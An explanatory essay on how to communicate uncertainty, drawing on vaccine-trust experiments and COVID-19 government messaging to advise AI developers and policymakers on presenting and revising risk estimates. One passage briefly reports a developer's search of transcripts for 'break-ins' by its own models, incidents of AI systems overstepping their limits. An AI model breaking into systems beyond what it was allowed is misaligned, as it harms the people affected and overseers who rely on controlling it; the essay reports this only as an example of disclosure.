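Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, asked 328 UK adults to imagine an announcement by a government representative. Dries, McDowell and colleagues, in *When evidence changes*, gave 800 people a statement from a health authority about a fictitious vaccine. Stedtnitz and colleagues gave figures from a vaccine's manufacturer to 2,165 UK residents.

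| Study | First message | Later news | Effect of having admitted uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batteux and colleagues | "60% effective", or between 50% and 70% with a reason | Nearer 40% effective | Smaller loss of trust and of intention to be vaccinated |
| Dries and colleagues | No link to heart inflammation, with or without a statement of doubt | The statement was wrong | Smaller loss of trust |
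| Stedtnitz and colleagues, effectiveness | 90% effective, with or without a range of 83% to 97% | 83% effective | Higher intention to be vaccinated |
| Stedtnitz and colleagues, safety | Serious side effects in 2 in 10,000 people, with or without a range of 1 to 6 | 6 in 10,000 | No clear effect |

In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, the two announcements did equally well at first. Once people learned that the vaccine was only about 40% effective, those who had heard the confident version lost more trust in the representative (*d* = 0.34), and their intention to be vaccinated fell more (also *d* = 0.34). The trust result is firmer, because the gap in intention after the bad news was only *d* = 0.20 and could be due to chance. Trust fell sharply in both groups, so admitting uncertainty reduced the loss but did not prevent it.

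The new figure of 40% was below the stated range of 50% to 70%, yet the uncertain version did less harm to trust than the confident version, which gave a single number. The range itself may have helped, or the explanation that came with it, in which the representative admitted that there might be things "we don't know yet". The confident version also promised that the government would be able to lift restrictions, and some of the extra loss of trust may have been a reaction to that promise.

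Stedtnitz and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the main figure the same and adding only a range, or a range and an explanation. Their results also suggest that a range helps by leaving fewer people surprised. Among people who had seen only "90%", 11% thought the later figure of 83% was about what they had expected, compared with 30% of those who had also seen the range. Most people were still disappointed. In the safety version, 36% of those who had seen only "2 in 10,000" thought 6 in 10,000 was about what they had expected, even though the risk had tripled. The result was probably weaker there because there was less disappointment for a range to prevent.

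Explaining the range made little difference to these results. It slightly lowered people's initial perception of the vaccine's safety, perhaps because the explanation mentioned that side effects might appear later. In the study of 800 people, the health authority attributed its uncertainty either to the small number of people vaccinated so far or to the difficulty of tracking patients. Explaining the uncertainty didn't appear to harm trust, according to Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), an interview with the lead researcher, Charlotte Dries.

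These are still artificial situations. People read about an imaginary vaccine online and got the bad news minutes later, while the first message was fresh in their minds. In real life they might have forgotten it, although journalists are good at finding old quotes and might have reminded them. The participants were not typical either. Undark describes those in the study of 800 people as mostly young and educated, and those in the study by Stedtnitz and colleagues were unusually willing to be vaccinated. Each study also included only one change in the evidence, so we can't learn from them how people react to repeated changes.

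Batteux and colleagues also cite some research that is closer to AI forecasting. When people learned that a terrorist attack had happened and saw the earlier forecasts, they found forecasters who had expressed uncertainty more credible and less to blame. In a study of investment forecasts that proved wrong, people had less trust in forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty, but they didn't withdraw their money. A study of geological forecasts found no difference. The benefit of expressing uncertainty therefore extends beyond vaccines, though it wasn't found in every study.

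### Bad news, told plainly or vaguely

Sometimes the speaker already knows the bad news and has to decide how clearly to give it. Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested this in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), using descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans.

Openness about the vaccine's negative features raised people's trust but lowered their acceptance of the vaccine, so a health authority that needs people to be vaccinated this month might reasonably hesitate to be open. But Stedtnitz and colleagues report that vague reassurance, such as calling the vaccine "sufficiently effective" and its side effects "acceptable", reduced willingness to be vaccinated almost as much as plain bad news did. AI developers use similar phrases when they call a risk "acceptable" or safeguards "appropriate", which gains them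 little if the finding transfers to AI.

A study by Kelp and colleagues supports the opposite approach. They found that people accepted vaccines more readily after a confident message than after an uncertain one, especially if they had been reluctant before. Stedtnitz and colleagues object that the messages differed in more than their certainty. The confident one gave very high figures, such as "100% effective" against severe illness, and the uncertain one gave no figures at all. That is a serious flaw in a test of uncertainty, but the finding is still a useful warning, because writers who want to sound cautious often take out the numbers too. The study also doesn't show how reluctant people would react if the confident message later proved wrong, and they might be the first to feel deceived.

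Some evidence suggests that openness earns more trust from sceptics than persuasion does. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive messages about vaccines and nuclear power with balanced ones that gave risks, benefits and uncertainties. People who were sceptical or neutral trusted the balanced messages more, and supporters trusted both about equally. Nuclear power is probably the better comparison for AI, since people argue about it as a public danger and can't individually opt out. However, the balanced messages differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, so admitting uncertainty may not be what increased trust.

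Surveys of people's own views support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. About 35% said communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and most of that group felt key information was missing. People aren't always right about why they hold an opinion, and those who distrust the authorities have a reason to blame them.

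### A rule for AI estimates

An admission of uncertainty costs a little now and helps later if the estimate changes. It is therefore worth most when a change is likely. If *c* is the immediate loss of trust, *b* is the loss it prevents after a revision, and *q* is the chance of a revision, admitting uncertainty pays off when:

```
q × b > c
```

In the international survey, giving a range lowered trust in the source by about *d* = 0.04, which was not statistically different from zero. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, the benefit was *d* = 0.34. On those figures, admitting uncertainty is worthwhile if the chance of a revision is above about 12%. If the true loss of trust were *d* = 0.10, the chance would have to be above about 29%. The exact percentages are unreliable because they combine results from different messages and speakers, but many AI estimates change far more often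 than that.

Communicators should admit uncertainty most prominently when an estimate is likely to be revised. The likelihood of revision should affect where they state the uncertainty and how much space they give it. They should always include it, because leaving it out would mislead people even if the estimate never changed.

| Statement | Is it likely to change? | Where to put the doubt |
|---|---|---|
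| The time horizon of the newest model | Yes, with new tasks or corrections | In the headline figure, as a range |
| The number of incidents found in a search | Yes, if the search may have missed some | In the same sentence |
| A panel's forecast for 2050 | Yes, with later surveys | Next to the figure, with the survey date |
| "4 of 77 novices with AI completed the core tasks" | No, but newer models may do better | Straight after the result |

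Anthropic's first search for break-ins by its models, which missed one of the four incidents, is a good example of the second row. A disclosure that prepared readers for this might have read:

> We searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. There may be more, because our search could have missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. We will keep looking and publish anything else we find.

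Statements of uncertainty should be worded specifically. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review by two behavioural scientists in the Canadian government, describes a scientist who lost trust by calling an estimate of how common long COVID is "of limited significance". A statement that strong makes readers wonder why they are being given the number. The review also describes an experiment in which telling people beforehand that guidance would change, and that this was a sign of scientific progress, protected experts' credibility when the guidance changed. But similar language didn't rescue trust in Spain's health ministry when it came in the same message as the uncertainty. An AI developer could therefore try announcing in advance when it will update an estimate, although it shouldn't rely on this to prevent criticism.

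If every result carries the same caveat, readers can't tell which results are less certain. Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on what happens when a speaker admits uncertainty repeatedly, as a developer does if it releases several models a year. Readers may stop noticing the caveat, or they may conclude that the developer never knows anything. A stable result should carry a shorter caveat, so that readers notice the longer ones.

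The rule is also better supported for reassuring estimates than for alarming ones, because the news got worse in all three vaccine studies. Someone who warns of an AI catastrophe is more at risk of the opposite problem, that the danger turns out to be smaller than they said. Admitting doubt early would probably help there too, but these experiments didn't test it.

### Speakers with a commercial interest

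The biggest gap in the evidence concerns who is speaking. The speakers in these experiments were mostly governments, health authorities and scientists, and Dries and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that most studies used fictitious speakers. An AI developer already has a reputation, and it makes money from the model whose risks it is describing. The figures in the study by Stedtnitz and colleagues came from a vaccine manufacturer, but the researchers measured opinions of the vaccine, not trust in the company.

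In the most relevant experiment, described by Gretton and Mastroianni, giving a range for the side effects of an acne drug made the speaker less credible than giving a single figure. A local doctor could avoid this by keeping the range narrow, but a drug company couldn't. Both speakers were hypothetical, and one experiment on acne treatment can't settle the question for AI. Still, it suggests that AI developers shouldn't assume they will get the same reception as a health authority.

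The effect of admitting uncertainty may depend heavily on whose interests it serves. A developer that says "Our tests may have missed dangerous behaviour" could lose sales, so readers have some reason to believe it. "Nobody has shown that our models cause harm" also expresses uncertainty, but it helps the developer argue against regulation. Companies have used doubt this way before. In the Undark interview, Dries acknowledges research by the historian Naomi Oreskes on how groups deliberately used uncertainty to create distrust of climate science. None of the experiments here compares the effects of doubts that hurt the speaker with those of doubts that help.

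Dries also distinguishes being trusted from being trustworthy and says scientists should aim to be trustworthy. This matters even more for a company. A developer with weak evidence shouldn't be trusted much, and wording that earns it more trust than its evidence deserves would leave the public worse informed. It should admit what it doesn't know because regulators and users need that information, whether or not they like the company more for it. It can also let outside evaluators examine the evidence and publish their own assessment of the uncertainty, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's.

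## Learning from government messages during COVID-19

The experiments on admitting doubt mostly used invented announcements. During the pandemic, governments and health agencies made real ones to whole populations and had to correct several of them in public. Nobody can say how much any one statement reduced trust, because no comparison group heard a better version. But the episodes show how particular wordings went wrong, and each episode has a close equivalent in AI. It is only fair to judge the speakers by the evidence they had at the time.

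### Masks

On 29 February 2020, Jerome Adams, the US Surgeon General, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in protecting the general public, and that a shortage would put health workers and their communities at risk. The shortage was real, but researchers had hardly studied whether healthy people benefit from wearing masks in public, so there was little evidence either way. Adams also didn't explain why masks would protect health workers but not the public.

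The US government began recommending cloth face coverings on 3 April, and the World Health Organization (WHO) changed its own advice on 5 June. WHO's *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020) begins with a list of the main differences from the April version. WHO admitted that it still had no direct evidence that masks worked for healthy people in the community. But it had more evidence that people without symptoms could spread the virus, including a Chinese study in which 9 of 63 infected people without symptoms had infected someone else. WHO also considered observational evidence from several countries, people's preferences, and how hard it is to keep a distance in many places.

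WHO's advice therefore changed much more than its evidence about masks did. That is legitimate, because good advice also depends on supplies, costs and the purpose of the measure. WHO recommended fabric masks only to stop wearers from infecting others, whereas Adams was talking about protecting the wearer. He was wrong to present a decision about scarce supplies as a fact about effectiveness. He could have said, "Health workers need the masks we have, and we don't yet know whether masks help the public," and would not have had to retract it.

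An AI developer could make the same mistake by announcing that a model "does not need" extra safeguards when part of the reason is that the safeguards are expensive or unfinished. If the next model gets those safeguards, people may suspect that the developer misled them about the first. The developer would do better to give the test results and the practical reasons separately.

### "No evidence" of transmission or immunity

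On 14 January 2020, WHO tweeted that preliminary investigations by the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of transmission between people. The same day, the WHO epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove told reporters that limited transmission was possible, especially within families. On 20 January, a leading Chinese government expert confirmed that the virus was spreading between people. The tweet reported the Chinese findings correctly but left out the possibility that WHO's own expert had raised.

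WHO used a similar phrase three months later, when some governments were considering certificates that would let people who had recovered from COVID-19 travel or return to work. WHO's *"Immunity passports" in the context of COVID-19* (2020) warned that there was "currently no evidence" that people with antibodies were protected from a second infection. According to UN News (2020), most of the relevant studies had found antibodies in recovered patients, but none had tested whether those antibodies gave immunity. WHO also worried that people with certificates would ignore health advice.

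"No evidence" therefore meant that nobody had checked. This was reason enough not to issue certificates, but someone who had just recovered could easily have concluded that they had no protection. WHO acknowledged the next day that its tweets had "caused some concern" and explained that it expected most infected people to develop some protection, but did not yet know how much or for how long.

Later evidence supported WHO's clarification. In January 2021, a study of British health workers found that an earlier infection cut the risk of another by about 83% for at least five months. New variants eventually made reinfection common, so WHO had also been right not to guarantee immunity.

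The equivalent AI statement is "there is no evidence that our model helps novices make viruses". WHO's second version is a better pattern because it gives the expectation as well as the gap in the evidence. If a developer's experts do expect some effect, it could write:

> We expect this model to give novices some help with laboratory work. We do not yet know how much, because the only trial so far was small and tested older models.

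### The chart of 4,000 deaths a day

On 31 October 2020, Boris Johnson announced a second national lockdown for England. Before he spoke, Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, showed a chart of possible daily deaths over the winter "if no changes in policy or behaviour". The chart, in *Slides to accompany coronavirus press conference CSA 31 October 2020* (2020), had four curves from different modelling groups. The highest, from Public Health England and Cambridge University, peaked at more than 4,000 deaths a day. Reaction's *What's all the fuss about?* puts the peaks of the other three at 2,700, 2,000 and 1,900.

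The curves were about three weeks old, and the modellers had not intended them as forecasts. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, explained in the Science Media Centre's *expert comment about one of the graphs shown* that they were preliminary work towards a "reasonable worst case" to help the health service plan. The modellers were deliberately pessimistic, assuming that each infected person would infect 1.3 to 1.5 others and that the regional restrictions already in place would have minimal effect.

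The highest curve was already wrong by the time Vallance showed it. Three days later, MPs questioned him and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a hearing recorded in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *UK Science, Research and Technology Capability and Influence in Global Disease Outbreaks* (2020). Andrew Griffith pointed out that the curve implied about 1,000 deaths a day by then. Vallance remembered the previous day's figure as 138. Whitty warned that Monday figures are always low, but still put the current level in the mid-200s.

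Vallance also had better evidence. The modelling groups produced a combined projection for the next six weeks, which had closely matched events over the previous month. It showed hospital admissions passing their first-wave peak towards the end of November. Whitty's case for acting relied even less on modelling, because the number of COVID-19 patients in English hospitals had risen from 536 on 7 September to more than 10,000 on the day of the hearing, doubling roughly every two weeks. Either the projection or the patient numbers would have supported the warning without the 4,000 figure.

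The slide carried a warning in capital letters that these were scenarios and "NOT PREDICTIONS OR FORECASTS", but the warning didn't work. The MP Graham Stringer told Vallance that most people would take home the message of 4,000 deaths a day, and Vallance said he regretted it if his explanation had not come across. The warning probably failed because of the setting, since viewers who are shown a scenario just before a government announces a lockdown will reasonably assume that the scenario is the reason for it. Vallance also told MPs that the further ahead a model projects, the more it becomes a way of seeing the general shape of an epidemic. If only the shape was meaningful, the chart could have shown it without a scale that reached 4,000 deaths a day.

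The exaggeration also mattered for the decision. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, noted that the health service had coped with the first wave, so whether there were 1,000 or 4,000 deaths a day could affect which policies were possible.

The statistics regulator objected mainly to the lack of transparency. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Why trust and transparency are vital in a pandemic* noted that the government published the sources for the slides three days late. Johnson had also referred to the reasonable worst case without the government having shared its data and assumptions. Vallance told MPs that he could not publish that document because it belonged to another part of government. In a letter to Vallance, Humpherson (2020), the head of the regulator, asked governments to do three things:

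- publish the data or their sources alongside any briefing
- publish a model's outputs, methods and key assumptions when referring to it in public
- release the underlying data when using statistics to justify a key decision.

Sir Patrick Vallance agreed that timely publication was very important (*Response from Sir Patrick Vallance to Ed Humpherson*). A health minister told the House of Lords that the regulator was "100% right" (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 9th November 2020*, 2020).

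Officials also had to correct the six-week projections after finding an error in the ranges. A note on the amended slides says the error "does not affect the insights" but doesn't give the old and new figures. Press reports at the time put the top of the range for daily deaths in early December at about 1,500 before the correction and 1,000 after it. Readers needed both sets of figures to judge for themselves whether the change mattered.

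Nobody can know how many people would have died without the lockdown. The first wave had peaked at 1,073 deaths a day, according to ITV News' *Covid* (2020), and Whitty called a return to that level "entirely realistic". The UK passed it in January 2021, after a more transmissible variant had spread. An earlier warning also proved sound. In September, Vallance and Whitty were heavily criticised for a scenario of 200 deaths a day by mid-November, but deaths in England and Wales were already averaging almost 200 a day by the last week of October. One exaggerated chart made this good record harder to defend. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the ONS release on deaths registered* (2020), the microbiologist Simon Clarke noted how close deaths had come to the September scenario, but added that the out-of-date projections had "muddied the waters".

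Conditional AI forecasts can be misused in the same way. For example, the biosecurity experts' estimate of a 1.25% annual risk of a major epidemic assumes that AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus. A minister who showed this figure while announcing a new law would make the forecast look unconditional, even if the assumption appeared in small print. The minister should first present the 0.3% estimate, which assumes no such AI capability, and should not use any figure whose assumptions are secret.

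### Vaccine claims that went beyond the trials

In late 2020, the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine became known as "95% effective". Among about 36,000 trial participants with no sign of earlier infection, 8 people in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group developed COVID-19 symptoms, a relative reduction of 95%. In absolute terms, about 9 in 1,000 people fell ill without the vaccine and fewer than 1 in 1,000 with it. The absolute benefit looks small partly because the trial had followed people for only about two months, so quoting it alone would also have misled people. People needed both figures and the length of the follow-up.

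The trial counted people with symptoms, and was not designed to show how often vaccinated people caught the virus without noticing or passed it on. Later studies began to measure this. In March 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported that two doses reduced infections, with or without symptoms, by about 90% among 3,950 health workers and other front-line staff. The CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, then said in a television interview that "vaccinated people do not carry the virus". The agency corrected her within days. In July, President Biden told an audience, "You're not going to get COVID if you have these vaccinations." Less than a week later, the CDC again advised vaccinated people in areas of high transmission to wear masks indoors, because some were catching and spreading the new Delta variant.

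Some officials also adjusted numbers to suit their audience. Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease expert, gradually raised his public estimate of the vaccination rate needed for herd immunity from 60–70% to as much as 85%. He later said he had based the changes partly on what he thought the public was ready to hear. Changing an estimate for that reason gives people grounds to doubt the speaker's other estimates, including honest ones.

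Official information often lacked numbers. Researchers examined general health advice on more than 2,500 websites from bodies such as WHO, the CDC and Britain's National Health Service, and found that 84% of claims about healthy behaviour did not include the size of the effect. Only 1% gave it in absolute numbers. In the survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people in Germany, 340 thought that information about COVID-19 had been missing. When asked what they had missed most, 42% of these 340 chose detailed figures on side effects, and 16% chose an explanation of what "90% protection" referred to.

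Participants in the same survey ranked four messages about a vaccine by how trustworthy they seemed. The message with absolute figures for benefits and harms came first for 28% of them, and the one that gave only "90% effectiveness" came first for 29%. The reason to use absolute figures is that they tell people more, but this result gives no sign that they also win more trust.

A claim that an AI model's safeguards "block 95% of harmful requests" is like the vaccine figure in that it leaves out how many harmful requests there are, and so how many get through. It also applies only to the kinds of request that someone tested. A developer who then says the model "cannot be used" to make weapons makes Walensky's mistake, because a high success rate on one measure doesn't justify an absolute promise on another.

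### Weighing the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits and harms

By the end of March 2021, Britain had given more than 20 million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine. Regulators knew of 79 people who had developed a rare kind of blood clot after it, 19 of whom had died. On 7 April, government advisers recommended offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine where possible. Jonathan Van-Tam, England's deputy chief medical officer, explained the decision with charts from the Winton Centre, a group at Cambridge University that studied risk communication. For every 100,000 people in their twenties, the charts showed:

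| Exposure to the virus | Intensive-care admissions prevented in 16 weeks | Serious clots caused by the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Medium | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| High | 6.9 | 1.1 |

Exposure in Britain at the time was close to the low level, where the harm slightly exceeded the benefit. But for people in their sixties, 14.1 admissions were prevented even at low exposure, compared with 0.2 clots.

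These are the best charts in any of the five episodes. They show benefits and harms for the same number of people, state the period the benefits cover, and show how the balance depends on age and the state of the epidemic, so people could see in advance what might change the advice. In May, with infections low and more clots reported, the advisers extended the recommendation to people under 40, and nobody had to withdraw the earlier explanation.

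The charts had weaknesses too. The gap between 0.8 and 1.1 was probably too small to be sure which risk was larger, and the charts showed no uncertainty ranges. They also compared intensive-care admissions with clots, which are not equally serious, and left out the benefit of protecting other people.

The British public seems to have stayed calm. In YouGov polls, about three quarters of adults still considered the vaccine safe after the announcement, almost the same share as in March. Majorities in France and Germany had called it unsafe in March, after their governments suspended its use. But British confidence was already high before anyone saw the charts, so the polls show only that this degree of openness did not cause a panic.

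Denmark's health authority considered similar evidence but stopped using the vaccine altogether on 14 April. Officials agreed with the European regulator that the benefits outweighed the risks in general. They explained that Denmark had the epidemic under control, had already vaccinated most of its older people and had other vaccines available. They said the decision would delay the vaccination programme by several weeks, and that they might use the vaccine again if the situation changed.

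By September, when Denmark lifted its last restrictions, more than 80% of people aged 12 and over had been fully vaccinated. The explanation can't account for all of this, since Danes already had unusually high trust in their authorities. Petersen and colleagues found that openness about a vaccine's drawbacks can lower acceptance, but Denmark could tolerate that because it had alternatives.

An AI company makes a similar comparison when it decides whether to release a model that could help both defenders and attackers. The usual statement is that "the benefits outweigh the risks". Following the British and Danish examples, the company could also say for whom, over what period and under what conditions, although few AI benefits and harms can yet be counted the way blood clots can.

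### Wrong at the time, or overtaken later

People who feel misled may not distinguish a careless estimate from a sound one that became outdated. Communicators should, because they can prevent carelessness by checking more carefully, but they can't stop sound estimates from becoming outdated and can only prepare people for it.

| Message | Was it sound when made? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Masks are "NOT effective" for the public | No | The evidence was missing, not negative |
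| "No clear evidence" of transmission between people | Partly | It was accurate but left out a known possibility |
| "No evidence" that antibodies protect people | Partly | It was accurate but easy to mistake for "no protection" |
| Up to 4,000 deaths a day | No | Actual deaths were already far below the top curve |
| Two doses reduce infections by about 90% | Yes | New variants later overtook it |
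| "Vaccinated people do not carry the virus" | No | The CDC's own study had found some infections |
| Adults under 30 should have an alternative to AstraZeneca | Yes | The advisers later extended it as conditions changed |

Government messages were only one cause of lost trust. In May 2020, newspapers revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had travelled across England during the lockdown. Surveys by University College London then recorded a clear drop in confidence in the government in England, but not in Scotland or Wales, which had their own governments. Better wording about uncertainty would not have prevented that drop. Some distrust was older. The Independent's *Lack of trust in government triggered vaccine disinformation during Covid pandemic* (2026) reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found lack of trust in government to be a "significant contributor"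 to misinformation and to low vaccine uptake in some communities. An AI company that has lost trust through its conduct should not expect to regain it by presenting its risk estimates better.

### The UK Inquiry's findings and its own correction

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025) examines how governments in the UK made decisions during the pandemic. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces part of its summary. The Inquiry criticised ministers for repeatedly claiming to be "following the science". This claim and the lack of openness about economic and social advice misled people into thinking that ministers relied solely on their scientific advisers. The Inquiry believes this may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts received.

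A minister who claims to be "following the experts" on AI would create the same impression. To avoid this, the minister should also publish the reasoning about the burdens any restrictions would impose and who would bear them.

The Inquiry itself then overstated a modelling result. Its executive summary claimed that "modelling has established" that deaths in England's first wave would have been 48% lower, or about 23,000 fewer, if a mandatory lockdown had been imposed a week earlier. In February 2026, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected that "established" and "would have been" exaggerated the certainty of an estimate that rests on assumptions. The regulator also confirmed with Ferguson, whose evidence the Inquiry had used, that the model brought forward both the lockdown and the voluntary measures that preceded it, so the 23,000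 figure did not measure the effect of an earlier lockdown alone.

Connah (2026) replied for the Inquiry on the same day in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*. He accepted that "established" was too definitive and attributed the wording to condensing 800 pages into a short summary. The main report had used "estimated" and "could have". He announced stricter checks on the statistics in future summaries and promised to publish his letter alongside the report.

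The correction was quick and mostly candid, but incomplete. Connah replied that the original academic paper had not made the voluntary measures clear, and that Ferguson's confirmation "does not change the position". His reply explains how the mistake happened, but not what the 23,000 means. He also didn't promise in the letter to change the sentence in the summary. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Module Reports*, a web page listing the reports, mentions both letters, but someone who receives only the summary will not see them.

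### How to revise a public estimate

An AI developer, safety institute or forecasting group could avoid most of these problems by adopting a procedure before it publishes its first figure.

1. **Date the estimate.** Give the date of the underlying data as well as the date of publication, since the two were three weeks apart for the chart of 4,000 deaths. Publish the main assumptions at the same time. If they have to stay secret, don't use the figure to justify a decision in public.
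2. **Say what would change it.** WHO promised in June 2020 to revise its mask advice "as more data become available", which is honest but vague. The AstraZeneca charts were better because anyone could see that the balance depended on infection rates. An AI estimate could name a test result, an incident or a new model that would prompt a review.
3. **Announce the change with the reason.** Give the old and new figures together, and explain whether new evidence, new circumstances or a mistake led to the revision. Correct the original document as well, and tell the people who are most likely to have repeated the old figure.

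The second step is easier than it sounds if the forecasters have already answered the question, as they did in the survey that accompanied the laboratory trial with novices. A public notice of that revision could read:

> **Updated on *date*.** The median forecast for a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage is now 0.2%, down from 0.3%. The forecasters lowered it because a trial found no clear difference between novices who used AI and those who did not. The trial was small and tested AI models from mid-2025. If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without, the forecasters expect they would raise their estimate to about 0.7%.

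## Briefing policymakers and testing the message

Someone who follows the subject out of interest only needs to know that a forecast has fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%. A minister also needs to know whether the change affects a decision, which depends on the options and on how bad it would be to act needlessly or fail to act.

### Tying the estimate to a decision

Suppose an AI model has passed a dangerous-capability evaluation, but there is still a 5% chance that it has the capability. A regulator can allow the release or restrict it. Restricting a harmless model is a false alarm, and releasing a dangerous one is a miss. If F is the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss and p the chance that the model is dangerous, restricting is cheaper on average when:

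```
p × M > (1 − p) × F      that is, when      p > F / (F + M)
```

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. The table gives invented costs in millions of dollars and assumes that a restriction prevents all the harm.

| What is at stake | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Average cost of releasing | Average cost of restricting | Cheaper choice | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
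| Limited damage | 20 | 100 | 5 | 19 | Release | 17% |
| Severe damage | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 19 | Restrict | 2% |
| Severe damage, but hospitals are waiting for the model | 200 | 1,000 | 50 | 190 | Release | 17% |

The chance is 5% in every row, so two ministers can accept the same estimate and reasonably choose differently. Evaluators can estimate p, but how bad each error would be depends on whose losses count, which a minister should judge. The method stops being useful when nobody can put a believable figure on the harm from a miss. If a miss means human extinction, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any restriction, and the argument is then about how far to trust such small probabilities.

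A range matters most when it includes the threshold. A range of 3% to 10% wouldn't change the choice in any row, but a range of 1% to 45% could change it in all of them. The Institute of Medicine's *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013), guidance from the US National Academies to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reproduces a Dutch checklist of cases where uncertainty deserves more attention. These include results close to a policy threshold, errors that have quite different consequences in one direction than in the other, and possible catastrophes.

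A low probability can justify strong action, but people who see the action may assume that the probability is high. Baruch Fischhoff's *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2012) gives an example. In October 2005, he and his colleagues asked two groups of experts how likely the H5N1 bird flu virus was to start spreading efficiently between people within three years. Most public health experts said around 10%. They also expected 15% of infected people to die, so a 10% chance was reason enough for concern. The technology experts gave higher figures, and Fischhoff thinks they had probably noticed the health experts' alarm and inferred a high probability from it. News coverage left out the 10%, so when no pandemic came, officials could look as though they had predicted one.

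Axios's comparison of a 10% chance of AI catastrophe with the same risk from a plane also leaves out the options policymakers have. While a passenger can refuse to board, a senator has to choose between measures such as the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders has proposed, and the 10% figure doesn't show how much any of them would reduce the risk.

### How officials use uncertain numbers

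Unlike patients, who mostly decide for themselves, officials decide for other people and have to defend their decisions to critics. They also have little time, so *Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature* suggests short briefs with the details in appendices.

Policymakers seem to understand test results no better than other people do. *Behind the numbers* (Masters) describes a Royal Statistical Society survey in which 101 British MPs were told that a virus test wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 uninfected people, then asked how likely it is that someone who tests positive is infected. The question gave neither the base rate nor the test's sensitivity, so the correct answer was "not enough information to know". Only 16% of the MPs chose it, and 15% of the general public did. The MPs did better on a simpler question about tossing a coin twice, which 52% answered correctly,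 compared with 25% of the public.

For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations. Participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a programme on school enrolment. They then saw new results that were better or worse than they had expected, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none, and estimated again.

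The policymakers began with higher expectations than the researchers and were more certain of them, though they knew less about the programmes. People in all three groups changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. They also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the interval, but that result was often not statistically significant. In a simulation based on these biases, a typical participant who had read six studies would have a 95% range 2.2 percentage points wide, although the evidence justified a range of 3.2 points.

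In another part of the same experiment, participants divided money between two programmes and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choice. Those who saw wide intervals for a programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less and gave research 5.7 points more. People may therefore use information about uncertainty more readily when they have the option of finding out more. Vivalt and Coville also found that sample sizes conveyed precision better than the equivalent confidence intervals did. For the laboratory trial with novices, "4 of 77 with AI and 5 of 76 without" may work better in a brief than "0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate".

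Officials can also underreact to the size of an effect. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, asked US federal employees for the most they would pay for each of six invented programmes. The descriptions varied in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted and whether it changed the outcomes that ultimately mattered. The 192 participants came from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. They would pay only about 3% more for a programme with 10% more impact, and a sample of the public would pay 2% more.

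Some of this may reflect sensible concerns about things other than impact. But two simple aids made officials more responsive to impact, which suggests that part of the problem was that the calculation was difficult. When officials saw two similar programmes side by side, 10% more impact raised the value they placed on a programme by about 6%. When they had a calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost per person, it raised the value by about 5%. If the finding applies to AI policy, a minister who sees safeguards one at a time might value one that prevents ten times as much harm as another only about twice as highly. A brief should put the options in one table and use the same unit throughout.

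Evidence quality may be the hardest thing to get officials to use. For *What policymakers want*, Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos (2026) surveyed 1,713 US local government employees in November 2025. Participants saw pairs of invented programmes, described on 15 points such as cost and evaluation method, and said which, if either, they would recommend.

| Difference between programmes | Increase in the chance of a recommendation |
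|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable political conditions instead of unfavourable | 8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant result instead of a non-significant one | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of a focus group | 2.2 (could be due to chance) |

People also rated the research as more sound when the effect was large, even though the method was the same. If officials read AI forecasts in the same way, a frightening number will seem better supported than a mild one. Conveying large effects as percentage changes rather than percentage-point changes made them over 10 points more persuasive, so officials seem as susceptible to relative figures as patients are.

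These results call for some caution because only 0.7% of the people invited took part, only 2.5% of participants held elected office, and a table with 15 entries may encourage skimming. Still, a label such as "weak evidence" could easily have no effect on its own, so the writer should also state a consequence, for example "the evidence is weak, so a second test could change this advice".

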